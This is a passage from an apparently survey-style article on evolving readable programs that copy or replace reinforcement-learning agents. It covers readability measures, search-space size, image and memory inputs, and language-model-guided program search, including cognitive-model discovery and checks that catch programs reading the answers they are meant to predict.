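Raw running times would be a misleading measure of readability. In the 2024 study, programs with 64 tests took 79 microseconds per decision in plain Python, while the corresponding trees took 236 microseconds in a standard software library, a difference that has nothing to do with readability. Fast matrix routines can similarly make a large network look simple. Kohler and colleagues therefore unfold every policy into plain Python, with each multiplication, addition and comparison written out, before measuring its inference time and its size in bytes.

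The two measures correspond roughly to the two senses of simulatability. Time reflects how many steps a person would need to work out one action, and size reflects how much they would have to read to cover the whole policy. A deep decision tree does well on time but badly on size, because it has many paths and each decision uses only one. A linear formula is short, but a person has to calculate all of it for every decision.

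No class of policy was best across all tasks and both measures, so choosing trees over formulas or small networks does not guarantee the most readable result. None of the simpler policies solved the Atari game Seaquest, so it is unclear whether a readable policy for it exists.

Anyone can easily repeat these measures, including on evolved programs. But they give the same score to a test for "wall ahead" and a test on a meaningless feature if both take the same number of steps. They also count every step of the same kind as equally hard. A person finds it much easier to multiply by 2 than by 0.687, though a computer takes about the same time for both.

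### Learning what makes a formula hard

Virgolin and colleagues ran an online survey to find out what makes a formula hard to understand. They generated 1,000 random formulas and included questions about them, each with four options. In some questions, respondents had to identify a formula's graph or its approximate output for given inputs. In others, they had to judge its behaviour, such as whether its values stay within bounds as one variable changes. Respondents also stated how confident they were. The survey received 334 responses, each with eight answers.

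The researchers grouped formulas with similar structure and multiplied each group's share of correct answers by its average confidence. They then fitted a simple model to the 73 groups that had enough answers:

$$\text{readability} = 79.1 - 0.2\,\ell - 0.5\,n_o - 3.4\,n_f - 4.5\,n_c$$

Here *ℓ* is the number of elements in the formula, *n_o* is the number of operations, *n_f* is the number of non-arithmetic operations (such as sines and square roots), and *n_c* is the number of times one non-arithmetic operation directly contains another.

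The expressions 2*v* + 0.5*x* and sin(cos(2*v*)) + *x* both have seven elements, so a search that only minimises size treats them as equally simple. The model gives the first a readability score of 76.2 and the second 64.4, mostly because of the sine, cosine and nesting in the second. Hein and colleagues' complexity measure also gives a function such as tanh a higher weight than an addition, but the weights in this model come from readers' answers.

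Virgolin and colleagues then used the model in genetic programming, with accuracy as one goal and estimated readability as the other. They compared this with a search that minimised the number of elements in the formula instead, running each search 50 times on each of 13 datasets. At the same trade-off between the two goals, the formulas evolved with the model were either significantly more accurate or equally accurate. In the researchers' own judgement, they were also easier to read.

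The model explained only about half of the variation in formulas it had not seen, and some of its predictions are hard to believe. The model gives a formula with 31 elements and only arithmetic operations a score of 65.4, slightly better than sin(cos(2*v*)) + *x*, though few people would find the longer formula easier to work out by hand. The survey's questions may explain this, since judging whether a formula stays within bounds is different from calculating what it returns for one particular input. The survey formulas also contained no `if`, so the model cannot be applied to programs like those for the maze runner without a new survey.

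### The missing test

None of these studies gave readers a program evolved to copy an agent. The evidence on whether people can read such programs comes from the researchers who made them. Eberhardinger and colleagues, for example, found their own Connect 4 tree incomprehensible.

Testing a surrogate is harder than testing a replacement policy, because readers can misread the program and the program can also differ from the agent. Suppose readers work out the program's action correctly 80% of the time, and the program matches the agent in 90% of states. If the errors are independent, readers will get the program's action right and have it match the agent's only 72% of the time. A study that tested only how well people read the program would report 80%, and a fidelity score would be 90%.

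A useful experiment would ask people to predict the agent's next action in states they had not seen, and record separately whether they read the program correctly. It would need a second group that watched recordings of the agent without seeing the program. For the maze runner, most questions would have to be about junctions, or people could score well by always answering "forward".

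## What happens with images, memory, randomness and many variables?

The maze runner is an easy agent to explain with a program because it sees only 25 cells, each with three possible contents, and chooses among three actions. Even so, the search can try only a tiny fraction of the possible programs. Most other agents have far richer inputs.

### How fast the number of programs grows

In the maze language, a simple test checks either whether a particular cell contains a wall, open floor or the goal, or whether the agent faces a particular direction. That makes 25 × 3 + 4 = 79 tests. The shortest program with a test is a single `if` with two actions, and there are 79 × 3 × 3 = 711 of these. Replacing the last action with another `if` makes a longer chain, and each extra `if` multiplies the count by 79 × 3 = 237. The number of chains with *k* if-clauses is therefore

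$$P_k = 3 \times 237^k$$

The last column of the table gives the same count for an imaginary game on a 10 by 10 grid, with five possible contents per cell and four actions.

| If-clauses | Maze runner | Game on a larger grid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 711 | 8,000 |
| 2 | about 169,000 | 16 million |
| 3 | about 40 million | 32 billion |
| 4 | about 9.5 billion | 64 trillion |

Many of these programs behave identically, but the table also leaves out most of the language. For example, allowing conditions to join two different tests with `and` raises their number from 79 to 3,160.

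The maze study tried about 10,000 programs per sequence length, or one for every 4,000 possible chains of three if-clauses. Such a search can succeed only if good programs tend to resemble slightly worse ones. If three tests help only when all three are present, selection doesn't favor programs that have just one or two of them.

Banning redundant code can shrink the search. *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* illustrates the possible reduction with a toy language that has one symbol, `x`, and one function with two inputs. With each extra level of nesting, the number of expressions grows from 1 to 2, 5, 26, 677 and 458,330. A rule that forbids nesting in the second input reduces these counts to 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The study's actual rules are milder, such as a ban on "if not *b*, do A, otherwise B", where swapping the two actions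 makes the "not" unnecessary. Banning an expression also eliminates every larger program that would have contained it. These rules suit a search that builds programs up from small pieces, but ordinary mutation and crossover can keep recreating the banned forms.

With these rules, the study tested about two million programs per game in 20 minutes on a laptop. At that rate, testing every three-clause chain for the maze runner would take almost seven hours, and testing every four-clause chain would take about 66 days. Checking programs against recorded decisions is faster than playing a game, but adding a fifth clause would again multiply the time by 237.

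### What the language leaves out

However large the search, it can find only programs that the language can express. For Pong, a sensible designer might include terms for the ball and the player's own paddle but not for the opponent's. Yet trained agents, like the copied Pong program in the previous section, can rely on the opponent's paddle, which closely follows the ball. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) discovered this reliance in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*. When they made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing, the agents did no better than random play.

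If someone evolved a surrogate for such an agent in the language that omits the opponent's paddle, the search would probably find "move towards the ball's height". This rule would match the agent's actions in most recorded states but depend on the wrong object.

Delfosse and colleagues also removed the opponent from the inputs and trained new agents, which could play whether or not the opponent was visible. Leaving out a term can therefore improve a replacement policy by preventing it from learning a bad habit, but doing so when explaining an existing agent hides the habit without removing it.

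The language may also lack a relation between objects. To decide whether the ball is above the paddle, a program needs to compare their heights. If it can only compare each height with a fixed number, it needs many tests to get nearly the same result. Kohler and colleagues (2024) found that decision trees came close to their Atari agents only when a test could use the difference between two features. Delfosse and colleagues removed the relations between objects from their agents' inputs. This hurt decision trees in six of nine games but neural networks in only one, because a network can compute a distance itself.

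Adding relations makes the language more expressive but enlarges the search. Seaquest has 172 features, which give 14,706 possible differences between pairs. Kohler and colleagues dropped features that never change, which left 54 features and 1,431 differences. Without this step, their method ran out of memory on the games with the most features. The resulting programs cannot describe how the agent would respond if a dropped feature, such as the position of a ladder, did change.

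How accurately a program can copy an agent also depends on the actions its language allows. In one of the continuous games, a neural agent learned to circle a button and press it rapidly. The programs discovered the same trick, but their language did not let them press as often, so no program in that language could have copied the agent accurately. The neural agent scored 157 and the best program scored 24.

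### Images

A single pixel is almost useless as a feature because a test such as "pixel 4,310 is brighter than 0.6" means little to a reader, and the pixel may show the ball in one frame and the background in the next. Larger inputs also need larger policies, which makes the search space grow exponentially, as O'Connor, Nash and colleagues (2025) note in *Playing Atari Space Invaders with Sparse Cosine Optimized Policy Evolution*. They compress the screen with the discrete cosine transform, which describes an image as a sum of wave patterns. This gives the evolved policy fewer inputs, but a rule about wave patterns is no easier to understand than a rule about pixels.

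A more readable option is to turn the screen into a list of objects and their positions. *OCAtari* (2023) does this for Atari games, either by reading the game's memory or by analysing the image. Reading the memory is almost perfectly accurate, but a robot with a camera has no game memory to read. It needs an object detector, which is usually a neural network, so part of the decision becomes opaque again. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2024) used a trained detector to extract objects from Atari images.

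Detectors also make mistakes. To imitate them, Delfosse and colleagues hid each object 5% of the time and shifted the reported positions by a few pixels. Neural agents trained on these faulty lists did about as well as before in every game except Kangaroo. A surrogate program, however, can have the right rule and still choose the wrong action if the detector misses a ball that is visible to the agent. *OCAtari* also lists only small things that the player can interact with, so it leaves out the maze walls in MsPacman, which affect nearly every move.

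Custode and Iacca (2022), in *Interpretable pipelines with evolutionarily optimized modules for reinforcement learning tasks*, evolved the detector together with the program. Their vision module contains several small image filters, each of which finds the patch of the screen it matches best and passes on the patch's coordinates. Genetic programming evolves a decision tree that chooses an action from these coordinates, while an evolution strategy adjusts the filters. The method tries every filter set with every tree and scores each by its best result with any partner. To save time, it groups candidates that behave alike and tests one from each group, which avoided about 41% of the evaluations.

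They evolved pipelines for three Atari games in two settings. In the harder one, the game randomly skips frames, so the same action can have different effects. The table gives average scores from five runs per setting, with the best pipeline from each run playing 100 new games.

| Game | No skipping | Random skipping | Best neural agents, random skipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | -7.0 | 21 |
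| Bowling | 220.2 | 189.7 | 260 |
| Boxing | 92.8 | 48.6 | 100 |

Each setting had its own evolved pipelines, so the lower scores do not come from using a program in conditions it was not evolved for. Evolution did not find good programs when the game was unpredictable. One likely reason is that random skipping makes fitness depend on luck, and scoring each candidate by its best partnership favours the lucky ones.

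The best Pong tree from the easier setting suggests another reason. After simplification, it has only three tests. If the labels mean what they appear to, one compares the ball's vertical position with the paddle's horizontal position, which is constant because a Pong paddle only moves up and down. None of the tests compares the ball's height with the paddle's. Such a tree may work only because the game keeps repeating the same situations, which random skipping prevents.

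*Evolving simple programs for playing Atari games* (Wilson, Luga and colleagues, 2018) evolved programs that take raw pixels as input, without a detector. It used Cartesian genetic programming, which represents a program as a graph instead of a tree, so several later steps can use the same intermediate result. Each program has 40 nodes in a row. Four numbers define each node: two specify its inputs, one specifies its function, and one sets a parameter. Some functions process whole images, for example by averaging all the pixels. Each possible action has an output, and the program takes the action with the highest value. Only nodes connected to an output affect the action, so the rest can mutate without affecting it until a later mutation connects them. In each generation, one parent produces nine mutated copies, and a copy replaces the parent if it scores at least as well.

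The evolved programs outscored all the artificial players they were compared with in eight of 61 games. In Kung-Fu Master, they averaged 57,400 points, mostly by crouching and punching, against 22,736 for a professional human tester and 40,835 for the best neural agent. In Centipede, one early program used no information from the screen and just moved to the bottom-left corner and fired constantly. These programs are easy to read and reveal weaknesses in the games, but they would be poor evidence of how a neural agent plays. In Breakout, where such a trick did not work, the evolved program scored 13 and the best neural agent 767.

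The case for object lists has become stronger since then. With hand-picked inputs and some extra rewards, the object-based trees of Delfosse and colleagues did at least as well as image-based networks in nine Atari games. In *Code to Control* (2026), programs written by a language model over object lists scored higher in six Atari games than a neural agent trained for only 100,000 steps, though Atari agents often need millions. All these programs play the games themselves, so their scores show that objects are enough to play well, but not that an image-based agent bases its decisions on the same objects.

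### Memory

Some agents carry information from one step to the next. Such an agent keeps a set of hidden numbers *h*, updates them with each new observation *o*, and uses them to choose its action:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, o_t), \qquad a_t = \pi(h_t)$$

An agent that uses memory or chooses at random can act differently when it sees the same view. Suppose a maze runner sees one view 50 times in a recording, going forward 30 times and turning left 20 times. A program that reads only the current view must always give the same answer, so it gets at least 20 of these decisions wrong. Counting such conflicts before the search starts gives an upper limit on how often any memoryless program can match the agent's actions. Replaying the same history to the agent several times shows whether memory is the cause. If the agent always repeats its choice, the earlier steps made the difference, but if its choice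 varies, it is choosing at random.

Adding earlier views to the input is a simple remedy, but it makes the search harder. One earlier view doubles the number of tests in the maze language and multiplies the number of three-clause chains by eight. Ten earlier views multiply the number of chains by 1,331, to about 53 billion.

de Vries, Keemink and van Gerven (2024), in *Discovering Continuous-Time Memory-Based Symbolic Policies using Genetic Programming*, evolved the memory as well. Their policies contain a few memory variables, each with an evolved formula for how it changes over time, and another formula that computes the action from them. The researchers compared these policies with evolved formulas without memory and with neural networks that had memory. In one task, a policy moves an oscillating weight to a target. In the other, the acrobot has to swing up. The table gives the best scores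 from 20 runs, where values closer to zero are better.

| Task and observations | Formula without memory | Formula with memory | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillator, position and velocity | -57.3 | -49.7 | -48.9 |
| Oscillator, position only | -903.4 | -63.4 | -72.8 |
| Acrobot, angles and velocities | -115.3 | -112.8 | -98.5 |
| Acrobot, angles only | -250.0 | -110.2 | -101.5 |

Every formula without memory failed when the velocity was hidden, because a single position does not show which way something is moving. Some tasks with a limited view do not need memory, however. One program from the continuous games steers around obstacles using only the distances to nearby surfaces. It escapes from narrow dead ends but can get stuck in wide ones.

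Memory also makes a formula harder to read. The best acrobot policy for hidden velocities is short:

$$u = 1.87\,a_1 + \cos(a_2), \qquad \dot{a}_1 = 2.06\,y_1, \qquad \dot{a}_2 = y_1 - 2.68$$

Here *u* is the force, *y*₁ is the angle of the first link, and a dot means the rate of change. The variable *a*₁ is a running total of past angles, so a reader has to add up every angle since the start of the run to predict the force. The larger search space also made evolution less reliable. When the oscillator's properties varied between trials, most runs with memory beat every run without memory, but a few did worse than all the runs without memory.

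These formulas are replacement policies, and their memory variables need not correspond to anything in a trained agent. *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2018) starts from an existing agent instead. It compresses the agent's memory and observations into a limited number of codes and builds a finite-state machine from them. Each state has an action, and a table gives the next state for each kind of observation. This makes the agent's memory small enough to inspect, but a person still has to work out what "state 7" means. *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2020) identifies the states' lack of predefined meaning as one obstacle to understanding such agents.

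### Agents that choose at random

If an agent's choice varies even with the same history, a program that returns one action can at best give the most likely one, and the randomness it leaves out can be essential. Suppose a maze runner without memory reaches a junction where going forward leads back to the same junction and turning left leads to the exit. If it goes forward with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, it gets out after an average of 2.5 visits to the junction. A program that always takes the more likely action goes forward every time and never gets out.

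In other tasks, the randomness is left over from training, when the agent had to try different actions, and removing it does no harm. On classic control tasks, the tree programs of Kohler and colleagues consistently earned more reward than the agents they copied when those agents had learned random policies with PPO. This may be partly because the programs do not choose actions at random, but the study did not test this.

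A more faithful program would return probabilities, such as "forward 60%, left 40%". Its fitness could be the total log-probability that it gives to the recorded actions:

$$\text{fitness} = \sum_{(s,a)} \log p(a \mid s)$$

For the junction, this score is highest when the program's probabilities equal the recorded frequencies. If the agent's network is available, reading the probabilities from it is better, because a few recorded visits give only a rough estimate. Custode and Iacca suggest probabilistic trees for coping with random frame-skipping but have not tested them.

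### Explaining a policy in parts

If the whole policy is too complex, one can explain it in parts. In 2023, Eberhardinger and colleagues tried this on simplified versions of Asterix, where the player collects gold and avoids enemies, and Space Invaders, both played on a 10 by 10 grid. They added comparisons of objects' coordinates to the maze language and searched for programs that reproduce short stretches of a trained agent's decisions. They searched with enumeration, DreamCoder, and the language model CodeT5 with and without a library, but not with genetic programming.

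In the maze, enumeration and DreamCoder reproduced sequences almost twice as long as the language models could. In Asterix, all four methods did about equally well. In Space Invaders, CodeT5 with a library did worst. Across the three tasks, the longest sequences that any method reproduced had about 50 decisions. Explaining a complete run of 1,000 decisions would therefore take at least 20 programs, and two of those programs might give different actions for the same state.

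The programs may also have received less information than the agent. These games normally represent each kind of object in a separate layer, but the researchers merged the layers into one grid. If two layers marked the same cell, the merged grid could keep only one of the two marks.

The language model CodeT5 did worse with a library of reusable functions than without one in both games, although it extracted eight functions in Asterix and 23 in Space Invaders. In Space Invaders, it used complicated library functions even where the original building blocks would have been simpler. The researchers suggest making such functions less likely to appear, but did not test this. Given these results and the mixed ones from the maze study, libraries are useful for some searches but not all.

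Splitting a policy by situation instead of by time makes it clear when each part applies. Vacher, Beuve and colleagues (2026) did this in *Multi-Action Tangled Program Graphs for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Control* for Half Cheetah, a simulated two-legged robot with six joints. The number of joints matters because each joint needs its own program, and all the programs have to work together. Vacher and colleagues also qualify the earlier finding that evolved policies are competitive on eight simulated robot tasks. The policies matched or beat neural agents only on tasks with at most three action values, and fell behind on tasks with more.

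The robot has to get past five kinds of obstacle, including a wall, a low tunnel and a staircase. A small group of programs first selects the kind of movement. Each program computes a number, and the highest number determines either which movement the robot uses or which other group of programs makes the selection. Each movement consists of up to six programs, one per joint.

Ordinary tournament selection, which rewards average performance over all obstacles, did not produce a robot that could handle them together. Lexicase selection worked much better. It puts the obstacles in a random order, keeps the programs that do best on the first, then the best of those on the second, and so on. A program that does best on stairs can therefore survive when stairs come first, even if it fails on every other obstacle.

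The best robot was scored on each obstacle relative to robots trained on that obstacle alone, whose typical score is set to 1. It scored 0.95 in the tunnel, 0.77 on the stairs and 0.74 at the wall, but 0.32 in the maze and 0.16 at the jump. The programs that choose its movements use six of the 19 inputs, and Vacher and colleagues could trace which movement it uses for each obstacle. It uses the same movement for stairs and jumps, which may explain why it does well on stairs and badly on jumps.

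Vacher and colleagues call this flow of decisions fully interpretable, but it is much easier to read because the designers gave the robot the type of each obstacle as an input. The policy also includes another 30 programs that control the joints, and someone who wants to know why the robot falls at the jump would have to read those.

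## What changes when a language model writes the variations?

Random mutation uses no information about what a program is for, so it will almost never produce an improvement that needs three coordinated changes. A language model can make all three at once because it has learned from human code what programs for similar tasks look like. It replaces random mutation and crossover, while the evolutionary algorithm still scores and selects the programs. The model receives existing programs with their scores, often with a record of what happened when they ran, and writes a new program, usually in ordinary Python. Current models need no special training for this, unlike CodeT5 in the 2024 maze study.

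### One cycle of the search

Wang (2026), in *REFLEX*, describes a system that evolves controllers for simulated machines such as a lunar lander. A typical cycle has seven steps:

1. The algorithm draws three programs at random from a population of up to 16 and takes the best as the parent.
2. It makes a picture of the parent's run, showing for example the lander's path and when each engine fired.
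3. A language model that can read images, called the Critic, receives the picture, the score and a description of the task. It writes a diagnosis of what went wrong and why, but no code.
4. The algorithm uses the diagnosis to search a library of code snippets taken from earlier successful programs. A diagnosis of late braking might bring up a snippet that brakes according to altitude.
5. In a separate call, the Actor writes a new program from the parent's code, the diagnosis and the snippets. It never receives the picture.
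6. The algorithm runs the new program. If it crashes, the model gets one chance to repair it.
7. The 16 best programs stay in the population. Each snippet that the Actor reports using gains or loses credit, depending on whether the new program scored higher than its parent.

In other cycles, the language model works without the picture and rewrites a program from its code and score, combines three programs, or writes a new one from scratch. The algorithm favours whichever kind of change has worked best so far.

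MLES, a system from 2025, reads the pictures and rewrites the code in a single call. When a change fails, its records aren't enough to tell whether the model misread the picture or wrote bad code. Wang ran REFLEX and MLES ten times per task with 100 calls to the same language model. REFLEX typically solved the acrobot, pendulum and lunar-lander tasks after 13, 20 and 24 calls, compared with 41, 53 and 49 for MLES and 28, 46 and 43 for a version of REFLEX without the Critic. All three reached similar final scores on the lunar lander, so the Critic's diagnoses mainly made the search faster on that task.

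### Programs that do the task themselves

REFLEX and MLES both evolve replacement policies, as do the next four systems.

In *Synthesizing Programmatic Reinforcement Learning Policies with Large Language Model Guided Search* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 writes only the starting programs, and a random search varies them. One task in the Karel robot language requires the robot to find a key in one room and carry it to a goal in the next. GPT-4's programs had these two stages and earned about half the possible reward. Starting from them, the random search found a full solution within about 500,000 tested programs, while earlier methods had not found one after a million. When GPT-4 revised its own programs instead, they stopped improving after two rounds.

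Better feedback can make such revisions more useful. In *Code Evolution for Control*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) tried three ways of prompting GPT-4o to improve lunar-lander programs. With about 45 calls each, two methods averaged returns of 6.2 and 9.1. The third, which also gave the model statistics from each run, descriptions of failures and hints about the task, averaged 66.6. With about 200 calls, it produced a 59-line program that averaged 143.6 and landed successfully 70% of the time. A neural agent trained with PPO averaged 214 but landed successfully only 60% of the time. If these rates come from the ten episodes used to score each policy, the difference is a single landing. Videau's 2021 formula, evolved by random variation, also earned a higher return than the 59-line program, though on a version of the task with adjustable thrust.

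In *From Language Models to Control Policies*, Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write controllers for a simulated steel mill that rolls a hot slab thinner in up to 25 passes. In each round, the model proposes three strategies in words, chooses one, programs it and receives detailed results from eight test jobs. The best program from 52 runs scored 55.5, compared with 41.0 for a simple hand-written controller. But it broke the limits on force or torque 13 times in 81 further jobs, compared with four times for the hand-written controller. An automated audit proved key safety properties for all 174 programs it examined. The audit did not detect that the best program stalls under some unfamiliar conditions, because none of those properties required the program to make progress.

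Zheng, Ren and He (2026), in *Program Distillation*, tested ten language models on 27 standard control tasks and games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the starting programs averaged 0.204 and PPO agents 0.656. Programs written by the best model, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.728. Most of their lead over PPO came from tasks with a fixed list of actions. On tasks with continuous actions, the programs scored 0.633 and PPO 0.603. PPO had a single training run of at most a million steps per task. Changes to a program's structure succeeded slightly less often than changes to its numbers but usually brought larger gains.

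The teacher in this "distillation" is the language model, which contributes general knowledge about the task. The term could be misread as meaning that these programs explain an agent, because distillation normally means training a small model to copy a larger one.

### Programs fitted to recorded choices

The work closest to explaining an agent comes from cognitive science, where researchers study how people and animals make choices but can't directly observe the rules they follow. In *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) used a language model to evolve programs that predict the recorded choices of three species. For each species, the programs outperformed the best models scientists had written by hand.

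Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026) extended this work in *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*. They used five datasets in which people, rats, flies or monkeys repeatedly choose between options whose rewards change. Each program receives the last choice, the last reward and its own memory, and returns a probability for every possible next choice. A few adjustable numbers, such as a learning rate, differ between individuals.

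The search has two stages. The first selects programs only for accurate predictions and produces long, repetitive ones. By a standard estimate based on counting operations and variables, these take almost 13 times as much effort to understand as the handmade models. The second stage simplifies them without letting accuracy fall below a set floor. With the lowest floor, which gave up half of the improvement in accuracy over the handmade model, the programs took only 59% as much effort to understand as the handmade models.

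*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) applied the same approach to trained networks. Four language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5.1, each made 90,000 choices in rock-paper-scissors against simple bots. The researchers also had 129,087 choices by 411 people in the same games. For each group, they evolved programs and studied the simplest one that predicted nearly as well as the best.

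The program that models people's play tracks how often the opponent has played each move. The one for Gemini 2.5 Pro tracks how often each move follows the opponent's previous move, and the one for GPT 5.1 uses a still larger table. These differences fit the game results, in which both models won more often than people did. Wang and colleagues call these surrogate programs hypotheses and leave it to future work to check whether the networks compute anything similar.

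Another method explains one answer at a time. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) applies it to wrong answers to puzzles in which a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a hidden rule. A language model receives the correct program and one wrong answer, and proposes small edits to the program. The method keeps an edited program only if it reproduces that answer exactly. It found such a program for 49% of the human errors and between 51% and 63% of the errors by language models.

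These matches are ambiguous in the same way as short records of a maze runner, because two different programs reproduced a typical human error. Every program also starts from the correct rule, so an answer that came from unrelated reasoning can look like a near miss. Running the programs on the puzzle's own examples gives some further evidence. In one puzzle, the solver should pick the least common shape, but a frequent wrong answer fits a program that picks the rightmost shape. That rule works for the first two examples and fails on the third, so someone could easily make this mistake.

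### Testing the fit on new data

The studies of repeated choices score a program by the probabilities it gave to the choices that the subject actually made:

$$\text{normalized likelihood} = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t\right)^{1/T}$$

Here *p_t* is the probability of the choice made on trial *t*, and *T* is the number of trials. If a program gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 to two successive choices, its score is √0.4, or about 0.63. A program that guesses evenly among rock, paper and scissors scores 0.33.

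Two other systems use BIC, a related score that also penalises adjustable numbers. Lower scores are better. *Generating Computational Cognitive Models using Large Language Models* (Rmus, Jagadish and colleagues, 2025) presents GeCCo, which tests only about 30 programs per run. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (Kwon, Seo and Lee, 2026) presents DisCo, which tests 200.

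| Study | Held-out data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kasenberg and colleagues | Half of the subjects | About as accurate as neural networks on average |
| Wang and colleagues | Separate games | At least about as accurate as neural networks |
| Rmus and colleagues | A third group of participants, after one for the prompt and one for scoring | As good as or better than the best handmade models on four tasks |
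| Kwon and colleagues | One participant in five | Better than standard handmade models on three tasks |
| LeGris and colleagues | None, since each program fits one answer | Not applicable |

Kasenberg and colleagues refitted the adjustable numbers to part of each new subject's data and tested them on the rest. Kwon and colleagues did the same, fitting to the first half of each participant's trials and testing on the second. These tests show whether a rule's structure carries over to new individuals, but not whether a program can predict someone without any of their data. The equivalent test for agents would be to evolve a program on some trained agents and test it on others that started training from different random numbers.

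Wang and colleagues chose their simple programs partly by their scores on the test games, so those scores are probably slightly too high.

A program in ordinary Python can also base its prediction on data it should not use. Programs in the maze language cannot look up the recorded action, but a DisCo program receives the whole record. Kwon and colleagues therefore reject any program that reads the choice it is supposed to predict. They detect reliance on later data by altering those data and checking whether the prediction changes. They also reject programs that give different outputs for the same input.

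In one experiment with these checks turned off, 17.8% of the accepted programs gave inconsistent outputs and 2.5% used the choice they were supposed to predict, yet the average BIC still improved from 218 to 158. Testing on held-out data does not catch programs that read the answer, because they can read it for new participants too. GeCCo has no such checks during its search, and its final program was valid in only three of five runs on each task.

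### What the language model saves

A good language model produces far fewer useless candidates than random variation does. REFLEX tested an average of 27 lunar-lander programs in a run of 50 calls, while the maze study could test about 10,000 programs at each sequence length. LeGris and colleagues made a more direct comparison by trying every one-line change to the correct programs for their puzzles. These 16 million edits reproduced 26% of the human errors, about half as many as the language model's edits did on the same puzzles. The model could change several lines at once, and there are too many such changes to try them all.

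A search that uses a language model can require a lot of computation even if it tries fewer candidates, because each call to the model takes far more computation than a random mutation. Kasenberg and colleagues ran each stage of their search for 100,000 steps. Such a search can also find larger programs, but these are useful as explanations only if they are shortened afterwards. Even after simplification, the researchers often could not fully understand the programs with the highest accuracy floor.

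### A textbook rule in place of the agent's

A language model's knowledge of standard solutions helps it write a program that does the task, but can mislead a search for the rule an existing agent follows. Some Pong agents follow the opponent's paddle. A model asked to explain one of them would probably still write "move towards the ball", even if the programming language had a term for the opponent's paddle.

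Siboni and colleagues report that their steel-mill search strongly tended to settle on the industry's conventional strategies. Their prompt included background on rolling this kind of steel, so the language model's training may not be the only cause. The starting program can have a similar effect. When Kwon and colleagues started from a textbook model of learning, the average BIC was worse (74.5) than when they started from an almost empty program (70.6). The textbook start was also worse on a memory task, but much better on a planning task.

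Rmus and colleagues checked for this by running GeCCo on simulated decision-makers with known rules. GeCCo recovered the main features of two decision rules and a learning rule with two learning rates. For a simulated learner that tended to repeat its choices, it instead wrote a rule in which the values of options decay, which is a different mechanism that can produce similar choices.

All the planted rules were well known, so a language model that always proposed textbook rules could have done well on this test. A harder test would plant a rule that appears in no textbook, or use Pong agents already known to follow the wrong paddle. Researchers could also rename the inputs *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, remove the task description, and check whether the search still finds the same rule. Rmus and colleagues removed the description in one experiment, which made the fit worse, but that experiment did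 not test whether the description made the programs more conventional. They also found no sign that the model had memorised the prompts, but a model can be biased towards textbook rules without having seen a particular dataset.

Wang and colleagues also tested every program on every group's choices, after refitting its adjustable numbers. The program for people predicted the language models' choices less well than the models' own programs did, and those programs predicted people's choices less well than the program for people did. The search had therefore not written one generic program for every group. However, the programs for the two Gemini models and GPT 5.1 were nearly interchangeable, so differences between those programs are weaker evidence about how the models differ.

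With enough data, selection can also favour a rule that contradicts standard models. In one task, people repeatedly pressed one of four keys, and standard models predict that a longer run on one key makes a return to it more likely. In two of the programs that Kasenberg and colleagues evolved, a single press of another key erases the habit completely. These programs predict that, beyond a certain length, longer runs make a return less likely. The researchers then checked the recordings and found this pattern.

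### Names and comments that don't match the code

Language models give variables names such as "learning rate" and add comments, which makes their programs much easier to read than a nested list of cell tests. But running a program checks only its code, so a comment can be wrong in every generation without lowering the program's fitness.

Kasenberg and colleagues at first thought that their programs for the four-key task learned the value of a chosen key gradually, as standard models do. They then used a computer to remove parts of the programs and measure the effect on accuracy. A simpler rule that replaced the old value with the latest reward worked just as well, which looks more like memory than gradual learning. In a task with rats, the programs often computed a "model-free" value, which is learned directly from reward, but removing it usually made little or no difference.

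The same researchers used a language model to rewrite the simplified programs with clearer names and comments. They compared the programs' outputs before and after the rewrite, over 100 short runs with random inputs, to check that the code still behaved the same way. This test would not detect a false comment, because comments do not affect the output.

A comment that describes what the program does can be tested like any other claim. The excerpt that Guo and colleagues print from their best lunar-lander program contains this rule:

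```
if x > 0.1 and vx > 0.15:
    return 3    # correct rightward drift
```

When the lander is to the right of its target and moving further right, the program fires engine 3. In the standard simulator, that engine pushes the lander to the right and tilts it so that the main engine pushes it further right. The rule therefore appears to increase the drift that, according to its comment, it corrects. Starting an upright lander in this state and firing the engine once would show whether it does. Guo and colleagues present readability as the program's main advantage over a neural network but report no test of its comments.

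Another check is to replace all the names with meaningless ones, delete the comments, and compare how readers describe the two versions. If the descriptions differ, readers learned something from the names that they did not learn from the code alone. LINT could automate the comparison, though Bashir and colleagues used it to study useless code.
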